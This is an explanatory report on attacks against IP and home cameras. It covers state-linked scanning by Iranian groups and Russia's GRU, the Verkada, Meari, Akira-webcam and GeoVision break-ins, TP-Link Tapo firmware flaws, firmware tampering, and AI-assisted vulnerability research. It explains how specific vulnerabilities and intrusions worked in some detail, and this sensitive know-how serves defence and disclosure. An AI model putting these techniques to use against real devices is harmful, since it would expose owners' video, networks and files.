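The main source on the 2026 attempts is Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare*, published on March 4, 2026. The company tracks a set of internet addresses that it believes several Iran-linked groups use. Some belong to rented servers and others to commercial VPN services, which hide a customer's own address behind a shared one. Check Point looked for attempts from these addresses to exploit known flaws in cameras. For two of the flaws, one in Hikvision cameras and one in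 Dahua products, it followed the attempts by country from the start of the year.

The attribution to Iran depends on the addresses. Many customers can share a VPN address, and Check Point does not explain how it ruled out other users. The methods do little to identify the attackers, since Shykevich notes that working attack code for these flaws is public.

Check Point also counted attempts and does not report how many cameras the hackers got into. An Ars Technica article excerpted in beSpacific's *From Iran to Ukraine, everyone's trying to hack security cameras* mentions hundreds of attempts, far fewer than the 55,000 addresses that CameraSwarm's operator tried in one evening. The Iran-linked groups may have chosen their targets carefully, or Check Point may have seen only part of the activity.

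The addresses were used only against Hikvision and Dahua equipment, and Check Point lists five flaws. Two are in Hikvision cameras:

- **CVE-2017-7921** is an authentication bypass. The firmware accepted a fixed value in a web request as if it were proof of an administrator's login. A stranger could use it to take pictures, list the camera's users and copy its settings. Hikvision released fixed firmware in 2017, about nine years before the war. An owner who installs it late should also change the password, because an intruder may already have copied it.
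- **CVE-2021-36260** is a command injection flaw in the camera's web server. A web request could carry the command, and it gave the attacker root access without a login. Hikvision released a fix in September 2021.

Two more flaws are in other Hikvision products. CVE-2023-6895 is a command injection flaw in an intercom system, and CVE-2025-34067 lets an attacker without a login run programs on a server that manages security equipment. The fifth, CVE-2021-33044, is one of the Dahua login flaws that CameraSwarm's operator used. Patches exist for all five, so up-to-date devices were safe from these attacks. Taking devices off the public internet would also have blocked the scans, including on models that no longer receive updates.

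### Russia's watch on the routes into Ukraine

Better evidence of a government targeting cameras comes from NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (May 2025), a warning issued by 21 agencies from 11 countries. It concerns unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. By March 2022, the unit's servers were sending requests to cameras' RTSP video services, trying publicly documented factory logins and probably other guesses. If a login worked, the camera replied with a still picture and technical details of the video.

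In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 percent of the attempts were in Ukraine, 9.9 percent in Romania, 4 percent in Poland, 2.8 percent in Hungary and 1.7 percent in Slovakia. The agencies do not say how many attempts succeeded. They judge that the unit likely used cameras near border crossings, military sites and rail stations to track aid moving into Ukraine.

The same unit broke into the accounts of transport companies to find train numbers, routes and cargo lists. Knowing the schedule makes even one border camera more useful, because a viewer can check whether a shipment has passed without searching thousands of hours of video.

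The Dutch intelligence services described a similar operation in July 2026. According to Nozomi Networks' *Far from the Battlefield, Easily Hacked IP Cameras Help APT28 Track NATO*, a few of the hacked cameras were along military transport routes in the Netherlands. Euromaidan Press' *Russian hackers accessed doorbell cameras to track Ukraine-bound weapons, Dutch intelligence says* (2026) reports that many of the devices had default passwords and outdated firmware. Unique passwords would have prevented logins with factory credentials in both campaigns.

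### Can camera scanning warn of a strike?

Check Point suggests that attempts to hack cameras may be an early sign of a coming attack if the attempts come from addresses already linked to a particular country. It says Iran used cameras to assess damage and "potentially in some cases" before launching missiles. Cybersecurity Dive reports, without that qualification, that the hacking came before missile attacks.

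The dates before the war do not support a short-term warning. Check Point links three earlier waves of attempts in Israel to political events.

| Wave of attempts | What was happening | Time until the war began |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–15 | Protests peaked in Iran, which closed its airspace | About 6 weeks |
| January 24 | The US regional commander visited Israel | 5 weeks |
| Early February | Iran's leaders feared a US strike | About 4 weeks |
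| February 28 | The US and Israel attacked Iran | None |

No Iranian missiles followed within days of any of the first three waves of camera scanning. The fourth wave began in the first hours of the war, too late to warn of its outbreak. Risky Bulletin's *Iranian hackers are scanning for security cameras to aid missile strikes* dates the spike even later, to Monday, March 2, when Iran was already launching missiles and drones.

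The earlier waves may have had a defensive purpose. Iran was expecting an attack in January, and cameras in Israel or Qatar, which hosts a large US air base, might have shown preparations for one. A crisis can also lead to both scanning and missile strikes without the scanning being preparation for any particular strike.

Matching waves to events in hindsight is also too easy, because during a tense winter almost any date is close to a military visit, a threat or a protest.

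Once the war had started, a correct prediction meant little. If missiles hit a country on nine days out of ten, an alarm raised on a random day would be right 90 percent of the time. The Jerusalem case has the same problem, because the hackers gained access to the video six days before the June 23 attack, but the war had begun on June 13.

The overlap between the countries scanned and the countries attacked suggests a link, but countries are large. The evidence would be stronger if hacking attempts clustered around a particular port or air base shortly before missiles hit it, and not around similar places that Iran did not attack. The Russian campaign also shows that a government may target cameras for years in places it does not bomb. About 18 percent of the attempts in the agencies' sample were in Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia, where the aim was to watch shipments.

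The timing data make it plausible that Iran-linked groups become more interested in cameras during a crisis, but they cannot show whether anyone got into a camera, what the pictures were used for, or whether a strike would have happened without them. To test the warning claim, Check Point could record each alarm in advance, with a place and a time limit, and then count the false alarms and the strikes that came without an alarm. It would also need to compare these alarms with scanning by unrelated criminals, who may become more active on the same days.

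## Break-ins through a vendor's cloud and into company networks

In March 2021, intruders broke into Verkada, a US company that sells cameras to businesses, through its own cloud. In 2026, a researcher found that any customer of another supplier, Meari, could receive the messages that strangers' baby monitors sent. In a case made public in 2025, a ransomware gang encrypted a company's files from a webcam, and in 2026 criminals entered business networks through the software that manages security cameras.

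### Verkada, March 2021

Verkada's customers watch their cameras through Command, a web platform that also sends the cameras their settings and firmware updates. Verkada's *Summary* of the incident reports about 6,000 customers. Support staff used a separate server to change settings on many cameras at once, for example to brighten dark pictures. The server ran Jenkins, which runs scripts automatically, and was open to the internet.

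On March 8, the intruders got into that server through a configuration mistake and found the administrator login that its scripts used. Tillie Kottmann, a Swiss hacker who spoke for the group, says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Global hackers raid Verkada’s clients’ video surveillance data* that the login was in one of the scripts. Verkada's report adds that the intruders used Amazon's key service to decrypt the password. Encrypting it made little difference, because the server had permission to decrypt it for its work, and so did anyone who controlled the server.

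According to the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's notice *Security incident at Verkada*, the intruders also got around two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Logins used by scripts often lack that step because nobody is there to enter the code.

The login opened a support page in Command where Verkada's employees could act as the customer. The intruders could watch live video, open recordings and search them for people. Verkada had also built in a way to run commands on the cameras with root access. Kottmann told Bloomberg, in a story Fortune (2021) also ran, that getting root access took no extra hacking. The intruders didn't need a firmware flaw or a camera's password, so a customer with fully updated cameras was as exposed as any other.

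Published figures for the number of cameras differ greatly because they measure different things. The largest comes from the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed against Verkada three years later.

| Cameras | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150,000 | US government | Live cameras that the intruders could have opened |
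| Tens of thousands | Kottmann | Cameras that the intruders say they accessed |
| Up to 4,530 | Verkada | Cameras that may have sent any picture to the intruders' browser |
| 25 | Verkada | Cameras on which the intruders ran commands |

Verkada's figure of 4,530 cameras is a worst case that includes those shown as small preview pictures. The company estimates that the intruders viewed each camera for an average of 11 minutes, or about 830 hours in total. Because the break-in lasted little more than a day, nearly 30 cameras would have been on screen at any moment, on average. That fits pages of previews much better than people watching one camera after another.

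Verkada's *Security Update* (2021) reports that Mandiant, the outside firm that investigated the breach, reached findings consistent with Verkada's own. The count of 4,530 cameras still depends on logs that Verkada describes as limited, and the government faults the company for having no central logging. Even so, it is a better estimate of how many cameras the intruders looked through than Kottmann's figure of 150,000, which is the relevant number for judging how dangerous the login was.

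These cameras belonged to 68 organizations. Another 29 had picture files on the support server, bringing the total to 97 customers. Eight customers may have lost data from their door systems, including badge credentials, and eight had their Wi-Fi credentials accessed. The government's list of stolen data also includes password hashes, but Verkada found no sign that anyone had reached the database that holds them. The disagreement matters because someone with stolen hashes can test password guesses on their own computer without being locked out of the account.

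### What the intruders did with root access

One of the customers, the internet company Cloudflare, published a detailed record of what the intruders did on its cameras. According to *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (Graham-Cumming, 2021), they ran commands that showed which user they were logged in as, how the camera's network was set up and the office's public IP address. From a camera in San Francisco, they also tried to open an administration page that did not exist. They downloaded recordings of the office lobby that Cloudflare had kept to investigate a theft.

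The intruders got no further into Cloudflare. Each of its internal applications requires a separate login, even from inside the office, so a hacked camera on the office network gives an attacker little advantage. Cloudflare has reason to praise this approach because it sells products for it. The intruders also hardly tested the approach, since the recorded commands were simple checks. Okta, which sells login services, was another customer that the attacker named. It used the cameras at its office entrances (Bradbury, 2021, *A CSO's perspective on the recent Verkada cyber attack*).

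Cloudflare's monitoring recorded the cameras' connections, but Cloudflare learned of the break-in from a reporter 27 hours after the first unauthorized access. Verkada also found out only when a news outlet asked for comment, and then shut the intruders out within two hours.

Verkada checked whether the intruders had left anything behind by comparing the hash of every device's firmware with the expected value, before and after restarting all the devices. The restart would have removed any malware that, like Mirai, was only in memory. Verkada found no back doors. Malware with root access could in principle report a false hash, but nothing in the intruders' commands suggests they planned anything so elaborate.

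### The warnings and the 2024 order

The Justice Department alleges that Verkada had several warnings before the camera break-in of March 2021. In December 2020, an intruder installed Mirai on an old server that the company had used to build firmware, and used it to attack other systems. Verkada did not notice until Amazon alerted it more than two weeks later. The firm that investigated told Verkada to replace its credentials and stop sharing accounts. In February 2021, a second firm found serious problems with administrator privileges and logging.

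The Mirai incident could have ended much worse. Someone who controls a working build server can add code to new firmware before the company signs it, and cameras would then accept the altered update as genuine. There is no indication that this happened at Verkada, but investigators could not establish whether the intruder had taken any data because the logs were poor.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred the case to the Justice Department, and Verkada settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) requires the company to run a security program for 20 years. Employees must log in with a second factor that resists phishing and may access only what their jobs require. Verkada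 must test its network for vulnerabilities every four months and have an independent assessor review the program every two years.

Verkada also paid a $2.95 million penalty, but the FTC explains that this was for marketing emails, many of which gave recipients no way to unsubscribe. The break-in brought obligations but no fine. The Justice Department argues that cheap precautions, such as scanning code for stored passwords and giving fewer accounts administrator rights, would have prevented the break-in or limited the damage.

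An outside review in July 2021, four months after the break-in, also found that part of Verkada's system did not properly check who was entitled to a video. An attacker could therefore retrieve other organizations' recordings. Meari's platform had the same kind of flaw.

### Meari, 2026

Meari makes cameras, apps and a cloud service that other companies sell under their own names. Forkast counts 1.1 million registered devices in 118 countries, under brands including Arenti, BOIFUN, Luvion and Vimar. Underhill (2026), in *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*, puts the number of brands at more than 300. Parents comparing two of these baby monitors may not realize that both depend on the same servers.

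The cameras and apps exchange short messages through a broker, a server with a channel for each camera. A camera publishes messages to its channel, for example when it detects movement, and the owner's app subscribes to the channel to receive them. A subscription can also cover many channels at once by using a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name.

Meari's broker restricted which channels an account could publish to, but not which ones it could subscribe to. Beardsley (2026), in *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL*, describes this flaw, CVE-2026-33356, and rates its severity 7.7 out of 10. Anyone with a free account could use a wildcard to receive messages from cameras across the platform, but the flaw did not let them send commands to a camera.

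Sammy Azdoufal, the researcher who found it, received 14,204 messages from 2,117 devices. According to Underhill, this took minutes on the server for a single region. The 2,117 devices are about 0.2 percent of those registered, but they are only the ones that sent something while Azdoufal was listening. The figure of more than a million is a reasonable inference from how the broker worked, though some registered cameras are probably no longer in use.

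Many of the messages contained links to pictures. When a camera detected movement, it stored a snapshot with the cloud company Alibaba, and anyone with the link could open it without logging in. Beardsley (2026), in *Meari unauthenticated alert image access in cloud object storage*, rates this second flaw, CVE-2026-33359, at 7.5. An attacker would otherwise have had to obtain the links some other way, but the broker flaw let a stranger receive one moments after a baby moved and then open a picture of the nursery.

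Meari scrambled some of the baby monitors' pictures, but the method was weak. Reversing it required the camera's serial number, which was in the same message as the link. Azdoufal reportedly opened thousands of pictures, some showing children.

The links also never expired. Even if Meari repairs the broker, someone who collected links beforehand can still use them until the company deletes the pictures or restricts access to them. Storage services usually prevent this with signed links, which contain an expiry time and a value that only the vendor can compute. The server rejects any link that has expired or been altered.

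Underhill sensibly advises owners to install updates, choose strong passwords and separate cameras from other devices at home. None of this would have closed either flaw, because both were on servers that only Meari could change. Azdoufal also found hard-coded keys that Meari's apps and cameras share. These are harder to fix because replacing them requires new firmware on cameras already in people's homes.

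Azdoufal reported the flaws on March 11, 2026, and exchanged emails with Meari in April and May. Beardsley, whose company runZero helped with the disclosure, published the advisories on May 11, and neither records a fix. Meari had an earlier warning, according to the network security company Aviatrix, which describes an October 2025 disclosure that also involved wildcard subscriptions, in Meari's CloudEdge app. Aviatrix says Meari did not respond to the researchers. In October 2026, the CVE catalog added two more flaws in Meari's cloud that involve missing access checks.

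### The webcam that encrypted a company's files

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The group behind the Akira ransomware caused 15 percent of the incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2024. S-RM's *Camera off* (2025) describes one of the Akira incidents, in which the company's defenses stopped the first attempt and a webcam made the second possible.

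The attackers got in through a service that lets employees connect to the company's network from outside. They installed a remote-control program to keep their access, copied the company's data and moved to a Windows server. They tried to put the ransomware there in a compressed file, but the company's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software quarantined the file before they could unpack it. EDR software runs on each computer, watches what its programs do and stops those that look malicious.

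The attackers had already scanned the network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. One webcam had serious flaws, including one that let them run commands on it remotely. It ran Linux, and Akira has a Linux version. According to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, that version dates to April 2023 and originally targeted servers that host many virtual computers. The webcam had no EDR software, and S-RM doubts that its small memory had room for any.

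TechRadar's *Hackers spotted using unsecured webcam to launch cyberattack* explains how a webcam could damage files on other machines. The attackers connected the webcam to the other computers' shared folders, as an office computer would be connected. The ransomware ran on the webcam, read each file over the network, encrypted it and wrote the result back. No malicious program ran on the server, so its EDR software could detect only another device changing files in a shared folder.

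The webcam must also have had permission to change those files. S-RM does not explain how it got that permission, but the attackers had already logged in to a server and may have reused that login. Limiting which accounts could write to shared folders might have reduced the damage even with the webcam online.

Nobody was monitoring the webcam, and the security team missed its traffic to the file server, which should have stood out because a webcam normally has no reason to open a server's folders. S-RM recommends monitoring such traffic, changing default passwords, installing updates and switching devices off when not in use. The last measure is impractical for security cameras, which can't be off most of the day like a meeting-room webcam.

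### Break-ins through camera management software

Larger sites usually watch their cameras through management software on an ordinary Windows computer. In *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks*, Zorz (2026) reported on October 28 that the security company Huntress had found attackers entering business networks through such software. The next day, in *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software*, Fadilpašić (2026) passed on advice to treat cameras and their management platforms as possible entry points.

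Huntress' November report *GeoVision Camera Software Abused to Deploy XMRig Cryptominer* says that attackers abused GeoVision's management software at 13 organizations where it was reachable from the internet. They tried to switch off Defender, Windows' built-in security program, and installed software that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. Markovic (2026), in *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations*, writes that the attackers probably used one of three known flaws.

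Mining cryptocurrency is among the less harmful things an intruder can do with such a computer, and the slowdown it causes may help the victim notice the intrusion. But an attacker who can install a miner can usually install other programs too, and a management server is often connected to the rest of the office network. Other vendors have the same exposure. In 2025, researchers found a serious flaw in Axis's management software.

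Unlike the webcam in the Akira case, these computers can run EDR software and receive regular Windows updates. But those updates don't necessarily cover the camera software, so someone has to install GeoVision's fixes separately. In many companies, that may be the job of whoever installed the cameras rather than the IT department.

### Network segmentation and per-device access checks

Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts, with a firewall between them that allows only listed connections. A company might put its cameras in a separate part, where they can send video to the recorder but cannot reach anything else. In a per-device access check, a server checks whether an account has a right to a particular camera each time the account requests data from it. Logging in only establishes who the user is, so the server needs this check to determine what they may see.

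| Case | What segmentation would have stopped | What a per-device check would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verkada | Reaching the support server from the internet | Opening the cameras of customers who had not asked for help |
| Meari | Neither flaw | Receiving messages from strangers' cameras |
| Akira | Reaching the webcam from the server, and the shared folders from the webcam | Nothing |
| GeoVision | Reaching the management software from the internet | Nothing |

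Segmentation would have helped most in the Akira case, where blocking either of two connections would have kept the attackers from encrypting the files through the webcam. They could not have used the fingerprint scanner instead if it had been in the same restricted part of the network. But the attackers had copied the company's data before they turned to the webcam, so they could still have threatened to publish it.

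An ordinary access check would not have stopped the intruders at Verkada, because they had a stolen support login and support staff were allowed to see every customer's cameras. If access had also required, for example, an open support request from the customer, the login would have exposed only the cameras of the few customers waiting for help that day, instead of 150,000.

Verkada's customers could have done little to keep the intruders from watching, because the video reached Command over a connection that their firewalls had to allow. The intruders' commands arrived the same way. Segmentation could still have limited what the intruders did next from a hacked camera. Cloudflare's cameras could contact outside websites unrelated to Verkada, and a short list of permitted destinations would have blocked that traffic.

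Segmentation has the same limit in the Meari case. A separate home network for cameras would have protected a family's laptops from a hacked baby monitor, but the monitor would still have sent its messages to the broker, where a stranger could read them.

Management software is hard to segment because it has to connect to the cameras and guards have to reach it from their desks. A company can at least take it off the public internet and have outside staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which requires a login to enter the internal network. That login needs a second factor, since Akira's attackers got into their victim's network through a remote access service.

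## Reading and changing the firmware of home cameras

In 2025, the security researcher Simone Margaritelli, who writes as evilsocket, spent a weekend looking for flaws in the Tapo C200, a cheap home camera from TP-Link. Earlier researchers had reported several flaws in this model, and TP-Link had mostly fixed them. Margaritelli found that the firmware still contained a private key shared by every unit, and four flaws that an attacker could exploit without logging in.

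Reading a camera's firmware reveals the camera's secrets and its programmers' mistakes, and changing the firmware may let someone keep control of the camera after a restart.

### How Margaritelli read the Tapo C200's firmware

Margaritelli got the firmware without opening the camera. The Android app pointed to the cloud storage where TP-Link keeps its firmware. This storage required no login and held every version for every TP-Link device, including routers and smart plugs.

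The downloaded file was encrypted, so a tool that recognizes file formats could not identify its contents. Margaritelli asked Grok, an AI chatbot, to search earlier research on TP-Link firmware, and it found a public decryption tool. This tool gets its keys from TP-Link's website. TP-Link uses open-source software whose license obliges it to publish some of its code, and the published files include programs that contain the keys. The company seems to encrypt the firmware of all its devices in the same way, so the decryption tool works on many devices besides this camera.

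The decrypted file contained a bootloader, a kernel and a file system full of compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions that people can hardly read. Margaritelli used Ghidra, a free program, to translate these instructions back into something like source code, though without the original names of functions and variables. Margaritelli then concentrated on the code that handles data from the network, because that is the code an attacker can reach.

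TP-Link would have gained little by locking its firmware storage, since the same firmware is on every camera's memory chip. The open storage also helps researchers who report what they find.

### The private key in every camera

The camera uses the shared key to prove its identity when the phone app opens an encrypted web connection to it over the home network. Anyone who extracts the key from the downloaded firmware can therefore impersonate any C200 running that firmware. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi can put a computer between the phone and the camera, pose as the camera, and read everything while passing it along. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the phone is encrypting its messages for the attacker's computer.

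According to Margaritelli, the key protects a few of the camera's interfaces, so the attack doesn't necessarily expose all of its traffic. TP-Link's C500 had a similar flaw. The remedy is for each camera to generate its own key when it first starts, so that a key taken from one unit doesn't work on the others. If the next firmware version contained a new shared key, attackers could download it and extract that key too.

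### The memory flaws and the open setup functions

Two of the four flaws are memory-handling mistakes. The first is in the part of the firmware that lets other companies' recorders work with the camera. It did not limit how much a request could contain, and an oversized request crashed the camera until someone unplugged it and plugged it back in. The second is in the web server, which did not check whether the stated length of an incoming message was too large for the camera's 32-bit processor to handle. An excessive length also caused a crash.

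A crash is useful to a burglar, but memory errors can do more harm by letting an attacker run their own code on the camera. A program that writes past the end of the space reserved for some data may overwrite the values that determine which instruction it runs next, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can control those values. Margaritelli, who was unfamiliar with this type of processor, did not pursue that possibility.

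TP-Link's *Security Advisory on Vulnerabilities in Tapo C100, C425 (CVE-2025-14300), Tapo C200*, last updated in August 2026, now says that the first flaw allows a complete takeover and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10, compared with the 7.1 Margaritelli reported in December 2025. It also describes the mistake more precisely, saying that the firmware copies part of a name into a fixed-size space without checking its length.

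The other two flaws are missing login checks. The function that connects a new camera to Wi-Fi keeps working after setup for anyone who can reach it. A stranger can use it to disconnect the camera from its network. If they are within radio range, they can also move the camera to a network they control and use the shared key to read its traffic.

The last flaw reveals the camera's location. Another setup function lists nearby Wi-Fi networks, including the hardware address of each access point. Apple's location service can turn such an address into coordinates, so someone on another continent could locate the camera to within a few meters.

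Margaritelli found about 25,000 of these cameras directly exposed to the internet. In its severity scores, TP-Link assumes that the attacker is on the same local network, which is true for most homes but not for those 25,000 cameras. Probably somewhat fewer than 25,000 were vulnerable, since some will have had different hardware or firmware versions.

### How long the fixes took

Margaritelli reported the flaws on July 22, 2025. TP-Link promised a fix by the end of November and then postponed it. Margaritelli published the findings on December 19, after 150 days, and TP-Link issued its advisory the next day. The fixed version's build number appears to contain the date November 4, which would mean TP-Link had the fix ready more than six weeks before it warned its customers.

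Other models had the same Wi-Fi setup flaw. The build numbers in TP-Link's advisory and GCVE's catalog record show roughly how long each fix took.

| Camera | Date in the fixed build's number | Months after the report |
|---|---|---|
| C200, version 3 | November 4, 2025 | 3.5 |
| C100, version 5 | March 3, 2026 | 7 |
| C425 | May 18, 2026 | 10 |
| C200, version 5 | July 9, 2026 | 11.5 |

TP-Link released the last of these versions on August 18, 2026. By then, a working description of the flaw had been public for eight months, and trying it on TP-Link's other cameras was an obvious next step for an attacker.

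TP-Link assigns the CVE numbers for flaws that researchers report to it, and it also advertises having fewer of them than its competitors. Margaritelli calls this a conflict of interest. The evidence that it affects TP-Link's reporting is mixed. Three of the four flaws received numbers, but TP-Link's advisory mentions neither the list of nearby networks nor the shared key. However, GCVE also credits TP-Link with 109 catalog entries in 180 days, more than would be expected if the company were trying to keep its count low.

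### The two flaws from OPSWAT

The August update also fixed two flaws found by Khoi Tran and Thai Do of the security company OPSWAT. The more serious one, CVE-2026-15315, is an authentication bypass. At login, the camera sends a challenge and the app returns an answer computed from the challenge and the owner's password, which proves that the app knows the password without sending it. According to OPSWAT's *Authentication Bypass and DoS Vulnerabilities*, the firmware contained a second login path that accepted a value the camera itself had just sent. A stranger could send that value back and gain administrator access, possibly including live video and recordings.

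The other flaw, CVE-2026-15316, is also in Wi-Fi setup. The camera does not check the size of an encrypted password before processing it, so an oversized one crashes its web service.

OPSWAT reported both in April 2026 and says that TP-Link confirmed them on July 10. TP-Link's *Security Advisory* (2026) adds that the authentication bypass also affected the C120. The fixed version for that camera has a May build number, so TP-Link was probably working on the problem well before confirming it.

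In *Zero-Day Flaw in TP-Link Cameras Enables Covert Eavesdropping* (Muncaster, 2026), the security executive Dahvid Schloss argues that the bypass is less dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker must already be on the camera's network and someone who has got that far is "not after the baby monitor". His argument is reasonable for most households but less convincing for a small business, because the Akira gang was already inside its victim's network when it turned to a webcam. OPSWAT has also found a flaw, which it rates as critical, that could give an attacker full control of the camera. It is withholding the details until TP-Link has a fix.

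### Writing altered firmware back

Finding a flaw in firmware does not let anyone replace it. The name of the C200's update file suggests that TP-Link signs it. If so, people can use the published decryption keys to read updates but not to forge them.

Many cameras lack that protection. Rapid7's *Flashrom to Hexedit to Root* (2025) describes an exercise at DEF CON 33, a hacker convention in August 2025, in which visitors altered a smart camera's firmware. They started the camera in a maintenance mode and read its flash storage. They then deleted the stored hash of the root password, rebuilt the firmware and wrote it back. The camera started normally and gave them root access without a password. A signature check at start-up could have rejected the edited firmware.

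Some cameras are much easier to tamper with. *SD Card Code Execution Backdoor* examines a second-hand V380 Pro whose main chip has no secure boot and does not check the stored software for changes. To study the software, the researcher removed the memory chip, read it twice and compared the hashes of the two copies.

The copy revealed a flaw that can be exploited without soldering. Each time the V380 Pro starts, an update program looks for files on the memory card. Under certain conditions, it runs a script from the card with root access, without checking for a signature. The closest thing to a secret in this process is a device number, which is printed on the camera and included in its Wi-Fi name during setup.

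The researcher's script copied the home's Wi-Fi password, which the camera stores unencrypted, and added a backdoor to the camera's start-up files. The backdoor still worked after the researcher removed the card and restarted the camera. Unlike the Arlo camera that Folkesson took apart, the V380 Pro keeps some of its start-up programs in the writable area, so anyone with root access can change them permanently.

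The researcher calls the card function a deliberate backdoor. The program was clearly designed to run such scripts, though perhaps for factory workers or repair technicians. The intention makes no difference to an owner. The software dates from 2016, and the V380 app still reports it as the latest version for this camera. The researcher believes a newer model bought in 2026 has the same flaw but has not yet published a test.

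An update check can also come too late. On two other Tapo cameras, the firmware shut down essential services as soon as an update file arrived, before checking who had sent it or whether it was genuine. The check still kept altered firmware out, but a stranger could use the early shutdown to disable a camera until someone restarted it (GCVE, 2026).

### What altered firmware can do

Most of the break-ins described so far were temporary or left traces in the settings. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, and deleting the extra account removes the access that CameraSwarm's operator left behind. But altered firmware runs every time the camera starts, and it can survive a factory reset because a reset usually clears the settings without replacing the firmware.

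The app gets the firmware version from the camera, so altered firmware can report that it is up to date without installing any updates. It can also hide the attacker's account from the list of users, or change what the AI detects without changing the picture. An attacker can install it before the buyer receives the camera, which is a particular risk with second-hand cameras.

Tampering has drawbacks for the attacker. Altered firmware has to fit the exact camera model, and a mistake can stop the camera from starting. A genuine update also removes the alteration if it overwrites the part of the chip where the alteration is stored.

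Attackers can make some changes to flash storage remotely. In *Storm on the Horizon*, Mager and Forte found a remote command that replaced the contents of the file from which the Wansview Q5 read its serial number. The camera could then no longer identify itself to the vendor's cloud, and neither a factory reset nor a firmware update would repair it. The attack does lasting damage to the camera but does not take it over.

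### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

There is little public evidence of altered camera firmware in real attacks. The closest large case is *Operation CameraSwarm*, but the operator only added accounts to the Dahua cameras and did not change their firmware.

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker who controls a computer could install malicious firmware on a Lenovo webcam plugged into it. Lenovo has fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

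Attackers do make lasting changes to more valuable equipment. CyberScoop describes Firestarter, malware found on Cisco firewalls. It edits the list of programs that run at start-up, so it comes back after an ordinary reboot, but disconnecting the power removes it.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from the lack of known camera cases. Hardly anyone checks, because cameras usually have no security software and an owner who sees a normal picture has no reason to compare firmware hashes. Verkada did compare them on all its devices after the 2021 break-in and found nothing wrong. Botnet operators also have little reason to modify firmware, since they can reinfect a camera after it restarts. Lasting access is more useful to a spy who wants to watch one street for years.

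### An old web server under several brands

The Wansview Q5 is sold as a baby monitor, pet camera and security camera. In 2026, the security company Finite State found that its small web server had a flaw that had been publicly cataloged since 2002. Pesce (2026) explains in *A 20-Year-Old IoT Vulnerability Is Still Shipping in a 2026 Home Camera* that the server was meant to serve saved video images from one folder. It did not check whether a requested file was in that folder, a mistake called directory traversal, so anyone on the network could request files from elsewhere on the camera.

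Because the server had permission to read every file, Finite State's researchers were able to retrieve the camera's passwords and a token that logs in to the manufacturer's cloud, where the live video is. They also retrieved the web server program, studied it on their own computers, and found two more flaws that let a stranger crash the camera. They ran out of time before establishing whether either flaw allowed a full takeover.

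Wansview got this software from AjCloud, a company founded in 2018 that supplies cameras, apps and cloud services for other brands to sell. The flaw was already 16 years old by then, and attack code had been public since 2017. Pesce suspects that a developer once picked a free web server that worked and nobody looked at it again. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-56718* records the flaw in AjCloud's shared firmware, with a severity score of 7.5. The exposed data includes the home's Wi-Fi password and the camera's serial number.

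The serial number was valuable because, as Mager and Forte found in their earlier study, AjCloud's servers did not check whether a user was allowed to access a particular camera. Anyone who knew a camera's serial number could watch and control it through the cloud. The attack worked on fifteen products from Wansview, Galayou, Cinnado and Faleemi, and the trade publication IPVM had estimated that at least a million devices were connected to AjCloud. If AjCloud has not fixed its servers, someone who reads the serial number over a home network could keep watching from anywhere.

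Neither AjCloud nor Wansview answered Mager and Forte, but Wansview did respond to Finite State in 2026. It removed the web server, redesigned the video function and sent the update to cameras automatically. Finite State confirmed the fix only on the Wansview model it had tested, and Pesce advises treating other AjCloud cameras as vulnerable until someone shows otherwise. Buyers can't easily follow that advice because the software's developer isn't listed on the box.

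A software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, would probably have revealed this. Comparing the list with the public catalog takes a single search. Finite State sells tools that produce such lists, but the argument for using them is still sound here. A list would have helped less with the C200's flaws, most of which were in TP-Link's own code and in no catalog until Margaritelli reported them.

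### What AI tools have changed

Margaritelli also wanted to see how much AI could help, and used Anthropic's Claude models, connected to Ghidra, to explain what a function did and suggest meaningful names for it and its variables. After a few rounds of doing the same for the functions it called, the translated code was almost as readable as the original. The models found promising places to look, while Margaritelli chose the direction and tested the flaws. Margaritelli concluded that neither would have been as efficient alone.

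This lowers the skill that the work requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports on tests of 50 models by the security company Forescout. A year earlier, 55 percent had failed basic vulnerability research and 93 percent had failed to develop an attack. In 2026, all the tested models completed the research tasks, and half could write a working attack on their own.

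Encrypting firmware also delays attackers less than it used to. At the security company Bishop Fox, Claude recovered a private key and decrypted the firmware of a SonicWall network device, repeating work that a senior researcher had done by hand.

Analyzing a whole file system is harder, because a language model loses track of earlier findings as it works through hundreds of files. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built FirmHive to address this, and describe it in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*. It starts with one agent, a language model that can use tools and plan its own steps. That agent can assign a folder to a new agent, which can assign a file to another, and so on down to a single function. Each agent reports back to the one that created it. Agents that examine files also write to a shared memory, so the system can connect a setting in one file with the program that uses it in another.

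FirmHive produced 1,802 alerts on a standard collection of about 49 firmware images. Two conventional tools, Mango and SaTC, produced 1,109 and 644. Much of the difference comes from kinds of flaws that the older tools do not check for. For command injection and buffer overflows, which Mango does check for, FirmHive produced 1,206 alerts, only 9 percent more than Mango.

Zhang and colleagues checked 200 alerts that FirmHive had classified as real flaws and confirmed 142, or 71 percent. At that rate, about 1,280 of the 1,802 alerts would be real. They also checked 100 that FirmHive had classified as false and found that 26 were real. They count flaws that only someone with a valid login can exploit, so many of the confirmed cases are less serious than those in the C200.

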